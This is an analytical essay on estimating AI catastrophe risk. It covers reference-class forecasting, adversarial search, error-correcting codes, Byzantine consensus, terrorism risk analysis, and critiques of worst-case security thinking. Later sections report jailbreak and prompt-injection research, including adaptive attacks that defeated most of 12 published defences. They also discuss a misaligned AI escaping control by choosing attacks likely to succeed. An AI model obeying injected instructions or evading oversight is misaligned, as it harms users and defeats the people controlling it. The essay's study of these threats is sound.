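Planners often say that their own projects are too unusual for comparisons, as some people say of AI. Flyvbjerg calls this habit "uniqueness bias", and *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) reports that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than other managers. A city's first subway can be compared with subways elsewhere, but superhuman AI would be new to the world. Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) accepts that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes and that reference classes are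 harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Even for ordinary projects, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which he wrote with Garbuio and Lovallo, describes choosing the class as a matter of "both art and science".

### Candidate classes for AI

People who look for precedents for AI have a wide choice:

- **New technologies.** Many have killed people, but none has caused human extinction.
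- **Failed predictions of doom.** This class compares the fear of AI with earlier fears, whatever they were about.
- **Extinctions of species.** A typical mammal species has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in any year.
- **Arrivals of more capable competitors.** About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out after humans reached them.
- **Industrial revolutions.** These show how much a technology can change society but say little about whether it could end it.

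In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff used several such classes to estimate the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at most kinds of thinking. The table gives his estimates from each class of the chance of human extinction over fifty years. Each average is a weighted mean of several estimates within the class.

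| Reference class | What the estimates use | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0–67% |
| Threatening inventions | Number of past inventions without an extinction | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| Product defects | Recalls and safety problems of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | almost 0–58.5% |
| Current AI systems | Serious incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% | 0–0.1% |
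| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and others | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest, and the choices made within a class matter almost as much. To estimate what a newly intelligent species does to others, Freitas-Groff begins with the 50% of megafauna species that disappeared after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. That gives an average of about 6% per great ape species. If the class is widened to all 450 primate species, the average falls to 0.1%.

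The 3.9% for inventions comes entirely from a lack of data, not from evidence of danger. Freitas-Groff lists past inventions that might reasonably have frightened people at the time, none of which caused extinction, and applies the Jeffreys prior to this record. Grouping the inventions into about nine categories gives 5%, while counting about 81 of them separately gives 0.6%. He regards such figures as something like an upper bound because they ignore everything else we know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

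He expects estimates based on known extinction threats to be too low for AI. It is hard to kill every human by accident, and an AI with goals might pursue survivors, which an asteroid does not do. But scientists have studied asteroids for decades and know that a large one could do enormous damage, while the case that AI is dangerous relies more on argument. He had so few deaths from current AI systems to work with that he describes fitting a distribution to them as forced.

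Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to more capable species, followed by known extinction threats. His average probability of extinction by 2070 ranges from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on how he combines the classes. He thinks this justifies concern, though most of the classes do not support a probability of doom above 50%. He also uses comparisons with other species, governments, companies and past inventions to estimate the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control, and these averages are much higher, at 16% to 26%. Since an existential catastrophe includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, he expects its probability to lie between the two sets of figures.

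### The dispute over the outside view

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that forecasts of the distant future should start from a class of similar cases rather than from trying to picture what will happen. *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, quotes his story about a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle. Several times Hanson felt sure that he had tried a piece in every possible place, which suggested that pieces from another puzzle were in the box. He overruled the feeling because so many stray or missing pieces seemed unlikely. When he finished, one piece was missing and none were extra. Hanson thinks that a detailed argument can feel complete and still be wrong, and that the person making it will have trouble noticing. A detailed account of how AI will kill everyone could have the same defect.

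Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for ordinary projects. His essay *Planning Fallacy* advises people to ask how long similar projects took and to ignore whatever seems special about their own. But he thinks the experiments behind this advice support it only when the new case closely resembles the old ones, as this year's Christmas shopping resembles last year's. The invention of the internet was not much like the invention of agriculture, and someone else might compare it with television and get a different forecast. Yudkowsky calls such exchanges "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's class with one of its own and neither has a way to settle the argument.

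He also proposed that a comparison is only an analogy, not a reference class, if the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. By this rule, the history of technology is only an analogy for superhuman AI if the ability to make plans sets such an AI apart from every earlier invention. A sceptic could reply that the rule depends on which differences count. Companies build, test and sell AI, and governments can regulate it, as with most past inventions. The two sides would then be disagreeing about which features of AI make it dangerous.

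Freitas-Groff thinks the tennis objection is informative but doesn't defeat reference-class reasoning, because some classes are more plausible than others and a range of frequencies can help even if nobody agrees on a single one. He would use the classes to begin a discussion and then adjust the estimate in light of other arguments, which answers the objection that people use the outside view to end conversations. But this approach doesn't show that anyone can pick the right class, and his own weights are partly intuitive.

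In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander, proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". According to *Inside/Outside View*, he argued that its meaning had expanded too far and that people should use more precise words instead. He had heard people apply it to extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounded weird. He worried that these methods benefited from the good reputation of reference-class forecasting even though the experiments had not tested these methods. He did not object to the methods themselves, as long as people said which one they were using.

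Yudkowsky doubted that this would help, because people could misuse the phrase "reference class" just as easily. Others preferred to say "an" outside view, which at least makes clear that there are several. The proposal still has a practical advantage, because once someone claims to be using a reference class, others will naturally ask which cases are in it and how many ended badly. An appeal to the history of technology is a reference-class forecast only if it lists the cases and how they turned out.

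### Probabilities without a good class

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more sweeping objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They place reference classes on a spectrum from more to less useful. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin's odds. Insurers' estimates of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for their business. For a political event such as Greece leaving the euro, forecasters could use failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Extinction by AI is much closer to the less useful end. They say we can learn nothing from the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

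A good theory can justify a probability estimate for an event without precedent. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones occur. They can also use physics to work out roughly how big an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing comparable exists for AI, where the unknowns concern technology and government. They conclude that the published estimates of AI risk are guesses.

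Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that we can identify the best forecasters from their records. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however, the habit affects only 1% of forecasts and barely worsens the accuracy scores even for those. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart with a standard measure of accuracy, assuming the forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect them more equally and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, which is still far more than anyone is likely to make.

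Narayanan and Kapoor think the guesses are probably too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Also, under a common scoring rule, the penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is unlimited, so it is safer for forecasters to err upward. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are also reasons the guesses might be too low, but they find these less persuasive and don't discuss them. They justify this by saying that the burden of proof falls on people who want governments to restrict freedom. They want policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, rather than restrictions on AI development.

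One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as the essay also claims, that restrictions would probably increase the risk. The reader would add to their advice the condition that policies also be helpful if the risk is high.

This reply seems right about probability. Discrediting an estimate of 10% provides no evidence for 0.01%. A government that takes no precautions because the risk is unknown behaves as if the risk were small. Anyone who defends that behaviour by comparing AI with an alien invasion, an example Narayanan and Kapoor use twice, has also chosen a reference class. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the burden of proof concerns what a government owes to people whose freedom it limits. It doesn't depend on the risk being low, and someone who puts the risk at 5%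 could accept it. The reader's reply still doesn't settle how strong the evidence for a restriction should be.

### Choosing a class

A forecaster should choose the reference class before seeing the answer it gives. The comparison with newly intelligent species gives 50%, 6% or 0.1% depending on whether the class is humans, great apes or all primates, and each choice is easy to defend afterwards. Writing down the membership rule first makes it harder to pick the class that gives a welcome result. Having different people write the rule and do the count would be better still, since anyone who knows the history of technology can guess roughly what a given rule will produce.

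The cases in a reference class should also share the causes that matter. Roth and Tolbert give an example where they don't. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, was walking through his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so a calculation from race alone might have favoured her guess that he was an attendant. But the attendants all wore uniforms because of their job and Franklin wasn't wearing one, so his race was irrelevant to the question.

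For AI, this means asking what caused the harm in the earlier cases and whether the same cause could operate again. Humans destroyed other species partly by hunting them and spreading disease, which may have no counterpart in AI. Freitas-Groff replies that these are examples of a more general pattern, in which a species expands and uses its surroundings without regard for its neighbours. If that is the relevant cause, the comparison depends on whether an AI would be equally indifferent to us. People design AI systems and can try to shape their aims, which mammoths could not do with humans. Someone who thinks those efforts will succeed has a good reason to give the mammoths' extinction less weight as a precedent.

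It is better to report several classes together than to defend one. Averaging them into a single number hides how much the result depends on the type of mean. Across all his classes, Freitas-Groff's fifty-year estimates average 3.75% with an ordinary mean but 0.03% with a geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root. The ordinary mean is appropriate if each class is a rival hypothesis about the true risk. For example, someone evenly divided between a risk of 10% and a risk of 0.001% should put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, and the geometric mean of 0.1% would be far too low.

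Separate figures also show what a conclusion depends on. With Freitas-Groff's numbers, an estimate below 0.01% must rest mainly on asteroids and the other known threats. Alexander's range of one in five to one in three is higher than any figure for great apes in general. Leaving product recalls aside, it requires either a comparison with humans alone or inside-view reasons.

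## Why does a searching adversary change the odds?

A base rate is a good guide when new cases arise in the same way as the old ones. Railway projects run late for many reasons, but nothing searches for the one delay that the planners forgot to allow for. An adversary looks for such oversights and can cause a failure that would almost never happen by chance, so a long record of ordinary use is poor evidence about the danger.

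### One kilobyte of input

Yudkowsky put numbers on this difference in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a computer security professional. The professional imagines a system that receives one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, each of them 0 or 1, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2400. Suppose that 10^100 of these make the system do something its designers did not intend. There are then enormously many bad inputs, but they make up only one in every 10^2300.

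If a billion random inputs arrive every second for as long as the universe has existed, the system will receive about 4 × 10^26 of them. The chance that any of them is bad is about 4 in 10^2274, so random tests would correctly show the system to be far more reliable than any aircraft. But someone who understands how the system works doesn't have to guess at random, and may find a bad input in an afternoon.

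Searchers have this advantage because they can learn from each attempt. A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion settings. A thief who tries them blindly will need about five billion attempts on average, but one who can feel each dial click into place needs at most a hundred. Now suppose only one one-kilobyte input would open a system, and an attacker could check each of its 1,000 bytes separately. Each byte has 256 possible values, so 256,000 attempts would always be enough. Few real systems leak that much information, but weaker clues can also shorten a search enormously.

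Using a system on random inputs shows its average behaviour, while an adversary searches for its worst. A single bad input among 10^2400 barely changes the average, but it determines the worst case.

The philanthropist in the dialogue concludes that programmers have to outwit an enemy who may be cleverer than they are. The professional calls this almost right, but says the "optimization part" matters more than the "adversary part". Anything that systematically favours unusual states of a system will reach them more often than chance would, even if it intends no harm. A farmer's spraying, for example, selects for the weeds that survive it. If a system has no bad inputs, even the cleverest attacker will fail. Whether training AI systems involves this kind of selection is a separate question.

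In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives a reason to think about adversaries even if nobody is attacking. He argues that if someone trying to make a system fail cannot do it, the system will not fail by chance either. This is strong reassurance, but it requires a capable attacker who has really tried.

### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

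Many programmers can imagine an attack and block it. Yudkowsky calls this "ordinary paranoia" and thinks the security mindset also requires defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. His main example is a file containing the passwords of everyone who uses a computer. An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that an attacker will read the file, so he hides it in a specially protected part of the disk. The computer's safety then depends on the assumption that nobody can read that part of the disk.

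Encrypting the file doesn't remove the assumption, because the computer must store the decryption key somewhere. The programmer could encrypt that key with a second one, hide the second key elsewhere, and continue until there were seven. If an attacker had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But an attacker who can read both the file and the first key can probably read the whole disk, including the other six keys, so the true chance could be close to one in ten. The extra code for hiding keys may even contain the flaw that lets the attacker in.

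The better solution is for the computer to store only a *one-way hash* of each password, the result of a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. When someone types a password, the computer does the same calculation and compares the results. An attacker who steals the file gets only the hashes, and typing in a hash does not open the account. Security therefore no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the disk.

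Other assumptions can still fail. A user may choose "password" as a password, or an attacker may read a password from the computer's memory just after the user types it. Yudkowsky would still protect the file, in case someone finds a way to reverse the hash. He accepts that extra defences can help if they don't make the system harder to understand, but he wants the main defence to work without them. He also notes that two true assumptions are better than one false one, so relying on fewer assumptions is not always safer.

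The dialogue includes a real case from the blog *Freedom to Tinker*. Companies used to send automatic messages from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that any replies would go nowhere. Then a man registered the domain and began receiving the replies, including some with bank statements and others with information about military bases in Iraq. A careful company might have foreseen this, but a company that used only addresses it owned would have been safe without foreseeing it.

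A professional software security tester describes the same difference in *Security Mindset*, an essay based on more than twenty years of work. One organization hired the tester every year, and the tester reported the same flaw each time, because its programmers kept writing filters to catch the latest attack instead of correcting how their program handled text. By contrast, one common type of memory error disappeared from web applications after programmers lost direct access to memory. The tester spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible, but found practical ones for only about 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications. The tester also defends lists of known attacks, because the industry needed many examples to understand what a proper correction would look like.

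### Random errors and chosen errors

A guarantee against an adversary is harder to give than one against chance, and in some parts of computer science, such as error correction, we know exactly how much harder. A sender transmits a message as a string of n bits, and a fraction p of the bits flip on the way, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. To make the errors correctable, the sender uses only some of the possible strings, called codewords, and the receiver looks for the codeword closest to the string that arrived. The *rate* of the code is the number of message bits it carries per transmitted bit.

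If each bit flips at random with probability p, the highest rate that allows reliable communication is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Claude Shannon discovered this formula, which gives a rate above zero for every p below 1/2. If 30% of the bits flip, the rate is about 0.12, so sending a 1,000-bit message takes about 8,400 bits.

If an adversary sees the codeword before choosing which bits to flip, the achievable rate is lower for every p and falls to zero once p reaches 1/4, as Guruswami and Smith (2010) note in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*. Zhang, Budkuley and Jaggi (2019) give the precise limit in *Generalized List Decoding*. If p = 1/4 + ε, no code can have more than 1 + 1/(4ε) codewords. When the adversary can flip 30% of the bits, the sender therefore has at most six different messages to choose from, however long the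 transmission.

Suppose two codewords differ in 40 of their 100 positions. If 20 bits flip at random, only about eight will be in those 40 positions, and the result will still be much closer to the original codeword than to the other one. An adversary can put all 20 flips there and produce a string exactly halfway between the two, so the receiver cannot tell which codeword the sender used. To prevent this, any two codewords must differ in more than a fraction 2p of their positions. But in a large code, the average pair can differ in only about half of the positions, because at most about half of the pairs can disagree at any one position. A large code therefore cannot meet this requirement once 2p reaches 1/2, which gives the limit of 1/4 for p.

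The limit depends on what the adversary knows and what the receiver must deliver:

| Conditions | Share of flipped bits at which long messages can still get through |
|---|---|
| The bits flip at random | Below 1/2 |
| An adversary chooses the flips without seeing the codeword, and the sender picks the codeword partly at random | Below 1/2 |
| An adversary sees the codeword, but sender and receiver share a secret | Below 1/2 |
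| An adversary sees the codeword, and the receiver may give a list of up to three possible messages | Up to about 5/16 |
| An adversary sees the codeword, and the receiver must give the one correct message | Below 1/4 |

In the second and third rows, the adversary does not lower the highest achievable rate. The damage comes from fitting the errors to the codeword, which takes very little intelligence. Guruswami and Smith show that an adversary can enforce the limit of 1/4 while looking at only one bit at a time, if its method suits the particular code. This supports Yudkowsky's view that selection matters more than cunning.

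Codes that withstand errors chosen by an adversary can also be useful when there is no adversary. Some codes that handle random bit flips very well fail badly when errors arrive in long bursts, as they may on a real communication line. A worst-case code works for any pattern of errors up to its limit, so its users don't need to know what causes the errors.

### Machines that crash and machines that lie

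Computers that work together, such as those that keep copies of a bank's records, must agree with one another even if some of them fail. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), compare them to generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, even though some of them may be traitors. A traitor represents a computer that gives conflicting information to different parts of the system, whether through sabotage or a fault. The paper proves that if the generals use only spoken messages, the loyal ones can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total.

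Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose that a commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

- The second lieutenant is lying. The commander is then loyal, and the first lieutenant must obey the order to attack.
- The commander is the traitor and gave the two lieutenants different orders. The second lieutenant is then loyal, and both lieutenants must do the same thing.

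The first lieutenant cannot tell which explanation is right, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to obey the order he received. If the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies networks where messages may be late and nobody knows in advance how late. If faulty computers can only crash, meaning they stop sending messages, 2f + 1 computers are enough to tolerate f faults. A silent computer may be crashed or slow, so the others must be able to decide without hearing from f of them. The remaining f + 1 are a majority, and any two majorities share at least one computer, which prevents two groups from making different decisions. If faulty computers can also send false messages, the shared computer may be faulty, so the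 groups must overlap by more than f computers. That requires 3f + 1 computers in total. Tolerating ten faulty computers therefore takes 21 computers if the faulty ones can only crash, and 31 if they can also send false messages.

These figures also depend on message delays and signatures. According to a table in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, if messages always arrive within a known time, the system can survive any number of crashes, because the other computers can recognize a crashed one by its silence. With the same time limit, tolerating f liars still requires 3f + 1 computers, but if the computers sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge, the system can tolerate any number of liars too. If delays have no limit, no method that avoids randomness can guarantee agreement when even one computer may crash.

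In both coding and distributed computing, designers can calculate how much redundancy they need to protect against an adversary, because the threat model limits the adversary to flipping a share p of the bits or controlling f computers. It is much harder to say how many of a nation's defences a terrorist group could defeat.

### Terrorists who respond to defences

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents by the risk of a deliberate release. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, including the terrorists' choice of a target and a pathogen. A computer model multiplied these probabilities and combined the result with an estimate of the harm.

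DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the work. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reports mathematical mistakes, models more detailed than the data could support, and more basic problems with how the work treated terrorist behaviour. In a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the review committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) say that the experts had estimated terrorists' decisions as they would estimate the chance of an earthquake.

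Parnell and colleagues give the example of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to it using planes. Multiplying the two probabilities and the number of deaths together would have made the risk look insignificant. This example is weaker than it seems, because any one of thousands of plots should have a low probability, and the total over all plots might still have been about right. The committee's better argument is that terrorists examine the defences before choosing. In a draft passage that DHS (2008) quotes in its reply, the committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

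DHS replied that intelligence analysts had considered the terrorists' aims when giving their probabilities, and that a simpler second method had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. It also thought the committee's alternatives amounted to worst-case planning, since they assumed that terrorists know which choices will do the most harm. The US government could not always predict this after a decade of building models. DHS suggested that a model of terrorists' decisions should use the consequences terrorists expect instead of the true ones. It later promised in a public statement to adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable".

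DHS was right that terrorists can misjudge their own attacks. But even well-informed probabilities go out of date when the defences change. If the government stockpiles a vaccine against anthrax, a group that would have used anthrax may switch to another agent. A fixed set of probabilities would show the vaccine reducing the risk from anthrax without raising the risk from other agents. Parnell, who also took part in a later comparison of the two approaches, says in Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may understate them.

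The risk analyst Tony Cox had found similar faults in a formula that the US government used to decide which infrastructure to protect. The formula multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the harm it would do. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the formula ignores correlations between these quantities. An attacker who prefers weakly defended targets creates such a correlation.

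Gerald Brown, who had served on the review committee, and Cox took the argument further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They imagine that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and that the attacker learns the ranking. If he avoids the top two because they are probably well guarded, his knowledge of the ranking makes it wrong. If he instead trusts the experts and picks the attack they ranked first, the ranking proves correct, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

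A prediction can go wrong even if the attacker never sees it. In another of their examples, an attacker can strike one of two ports. An attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect one port well, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both moderately, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000. Since B is the attacker's better option, a conventional analyst would predict an attack on B and recommend protecting it well.

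Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and he attacks B. Otherwise he turns to A, where he has a 30% chance of success. The expected number of lives saved is then:

- **Protecting only B:** 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000.
- **Protecting both:** 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The defender should therefore protect both ports. The ports are the same as before, but the attacker can now investigate, which raises the probability of an attack on A from zero to 40% and his overall chance of success from 60% to 72%.

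### Adversarial risk analysis

Conventional risk analysis treats an attacker's choice as random, while game theory treats it as deliberate but usually assumes that each side knows a great deal about the other's beliefs and aims. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains that adversarial risk analysis tries to avoid both problems. This method analyzes the problem from the defender's point of view and uses probabilities to represent what she does not know about the attacker.

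Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that a defender faces. First, she would not know how an attack would turn out even if she knew what both sides would do. Second, she does not know the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs. Third, she does not know how he makes decisions, for example whether he calculates several moves ahead or follows a simple habit.

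The analysis has four steps:

1. The defender describes the attackers she might face and gives each a probability.
2. For each possible attacker, she works out what he would do in response to each of her possible defences.
3. She combines the answers into a probability for each attack, given each defence.
4. She chooses the defence with the best expected result.

If there are too many possible attackers to list, a computer can draw thousands at random and count how often each attack is the best choice.

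In the two-port example, suppose the defender assigns probability q to the attacker being able to investigate port B. The expected number of deaths is 60,000 + 120,000q if she protects only B, and 120,000 + 24,000q if she protects both. These are equal when q is 62.5%, so she should protect both ports if q is higher and only B if it is lower.

A strict worst-case analysis would leave out q. The worse kind of attacker causes 180,000 expected deaths if only B is protected and 144,000 if both ports are, so a defender who follows this analysis always protects both. Brown and Cox favour a rule of this type when the defender cannot say what the attacker might learn. But if q is 10%, protecting both ports leads to about 50,000 more deaths on average than protecting only B. Banks and colleagues similarly complain that game theory tends to favour expensive protection because it is based on the most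 damaging attack, although many opponents are less ruthless or less calculating.

Adversarial risk analysis still requires someone to supply the probabilities. Banks and colleagues say that the attacker's choice is the hardest quantity to estimate and that every version of the method takes considerable effort. They compare it to asking for a raise, which is likely to disappoint an employee who misunderstands how the boss thinks. The method is most useful when the defender knows something about the adversary's aims. If nobody has met the adversary before, the probabilities may be little better than guesses, which strengthens the case for planning around the worst outcome.

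### The record of defences in machine learning

Attackers who can adapt have also found failures in machine learning models. In his talk, Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that an image-recognition model identified correctly with 88% confidence. After a change too small for a person to notice, the same model was 99% confident that the picture showed guacamole. An attacker would gain little from this mistake, but it shows that a model can be accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on ones that someone has altered on purpose.

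Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on this problem in ten years, and Carlini says they made very limited progress. He wrote many papers showing that published defences didn't work. One of these defences had appeared at a leading security conference. The model it protected classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly and seemed even more accurate under the authors' own attack. Carlini changed one character in their test, and the accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

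In 2020 the best defences' accuracy under attack on a standard set of pictures was rising steadily, and Carlini was fairly optimistic. If the trend had continued, accuracy would have reached about 90% by the time of his talk, but it levelled off. He suggests that the researchers may have set themselves too hard a problem by giving the attacker complete access to the model and letting it alter any pixel.

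Language models have had similar problems. Developers try to prevent *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets a model to do something its makers forbid, and *prompt injections*, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against these attacks. The original papers had mostly reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and none proved robust. Two defences had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard collection, but adapted attacks got past both more than 95% of the time. More than 500 people also competed to defeat some of the defences, and together they succeeded in every scenario.

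The original tests had failed because many developers had tried their defences on a fixed list of old attacks, which amounts to using those attacks as a reference class for future ones. The results may have been accurate for anyone who repeats an old attack, but they were misleading about people who study the defence and then design an attack to get past it. The same problem affects other forecasts based on past cases.

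Nasr and colleagues gave themselves large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. The 90% figure is therefore not the share of real-world attacks that succeed, and a defence that stops casual misuse may still be worth having. The 12 defences covered a wide range of techniques but were not a random sample. If we treat them as one anyway, then by Laplace's rule, the next defence has about a 1 in 14 chance of surviving the same treatment.

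Carlini expects defences to be even harder to evaluate for language models than for image recognition. He can usually tell within two days whether a defence for an image model works, because there is a standard way to search for mistakes. He did not think anyone could do this for a language model. There are far fewer possible texts than pictures, which might make defence easier, but researchers would struggle to confirm that a defence worked.

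Newer models still have this problem. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that AI systems sometimes misbehave even on ordinary input, that attackers can trigger misbehaviour deliberately, and that nobody yet knows how to eliminate this risk. The best current practice is to assume that a model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. For example, a company might let an AI assistant read incoming email but not access the company's bank account. A hidden instruction to transfer money would then fail even if the assistant tried to follow it.

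## When does worst-case reasoning mislead?

A company gives up very little by keeping an AI assistant away from its bank account, so it can do this without asking how likely an attack is. Most precautions require giving up more, and nobody can take all of them. Some security experts criticize worst-case reasoning because it gives people an endless list of things to fear and no way to choose among them.

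### Criticism from within security

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues that worst-case thinkers imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. He says they weigh the dangers of an action but not its benefits, expect its supporters to prove that disaster is impossible, and let what they can imagine outweigh what they know. Worst-case reasoning can also support either side of a question. Allowing flights near the ash from an Icelandic volcano might cause a crash, but banning them might delay organs that patients need for transplants.

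This description fits someone who hears a frightening scenario and stops asking how likely it is, but not a careful security engineer, whose threat model limits what the adversary can do. Schneier also says that anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it. Both sides of the AI debate can use that rule, since superhuman AI and a law against building it would both be huge changes.

Most internet users ignore most security advice, yet the majority come to no harm in any given year. If attackers tried every method on everyone, most users would have lost money by now. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains the difference by looking at the attackers' costs. A thief who knows the name of someone's dog can occasionally use it to get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.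 An attack on a large population has to be profitable on average, counting all the failures, so many attacks that work on a particular victim would lose money if tried on everyone.

Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that the traditional threat model, in which one attacker tries every method he has against one victim, cannot describe the internet. Its two billion users would outnumber even two million criminals by a thousand to one. A criminal who wants money can use an attack such as spam, whose total cost hardly rises with the number of victims. But few kinds of attack work this way, and one that reaches millions of people soon attracts defenders' attention.

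The alternative is to put effort into each victim, but then the criminal must pick the right ones. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and that he needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit. He must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only 14 or 15 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. With a sign only as good as a mammogram, he would find one worthwhile victim in about 700 attempts. He would also have to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on in a form that nobody can reverse, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice.

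Predictions about industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, had a similar record. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, note that researchers had warned for nearly a decade of attacks on those connected to the internet. The number of vulnerable devices kept growing, but the predicted attacks had not come.

This protection depends on what an attack costs. Herley says that the limit disappears if an attack is free or the prize is infinite, and he accepts the traditional model for systems that need very high security. AI can make attacks cheaper, for example by looking up a million people's dogs, so people who were safe only because they weren't worth attacking may not stay safe. In *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster*, Häggström (2026) describes a surge in hacking in October 2026 after the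 discovery of flaws in the programming language PHP, which he blames on the superhuman hacking abilities of the latest AI models.

The cost argument is also weaker against extinction scenarios. A misaligned AI trying to escape human control would have a single target and no need to make a profit, so it would resemble the persistent attacker of the traditional model more than a spammer. But a failed attempt could lead its developers to shut it down, so it might attempt only attacks that were likely to work.

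### Claims that nothing can refute

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that although one successful attack refutes the claim that a precaution is sufficient, nothing can refute the claim that it is necessary. Refuting it would take a system that we know to be secure without the precaution, and no length of time without a successful attack proves that a system is secure. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but someone who believes that a thief will eventually guess it can still say that this just hasn't happened yet.

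As a result, security advice keeps growing, because each new attack adds a precaution and no evidence can remove one. The advice to use a different password for every account, for instance, would require someone with 100 accounts and random passwords of moderate strength to memorize as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. No one can say which precautions matter most, and a survey of 231 security experts found that they disagreed widely about this. Vague conditions add to the problem. No number of failed attacks can disprove a warning about "a sufficiently motivated attacker," because the attackers who failed may not have been motivated enough.

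Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. Lifeboats help passengers only if the ship sinks, so a testable claim about lifeboats has to be about ships that sink.

The claim that advanced AI will one day escape human control sets no date, so no period without an escape can refute it. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within ten years is better, because ten quiet years would count slightly against it. Herley's standard that a claim must be refutable is strict, since evidence can make a claim less probable without refuting it. Reassuring claims are easier to test, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they broke published defences against jailbreaks.

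### The demand for a demonstration

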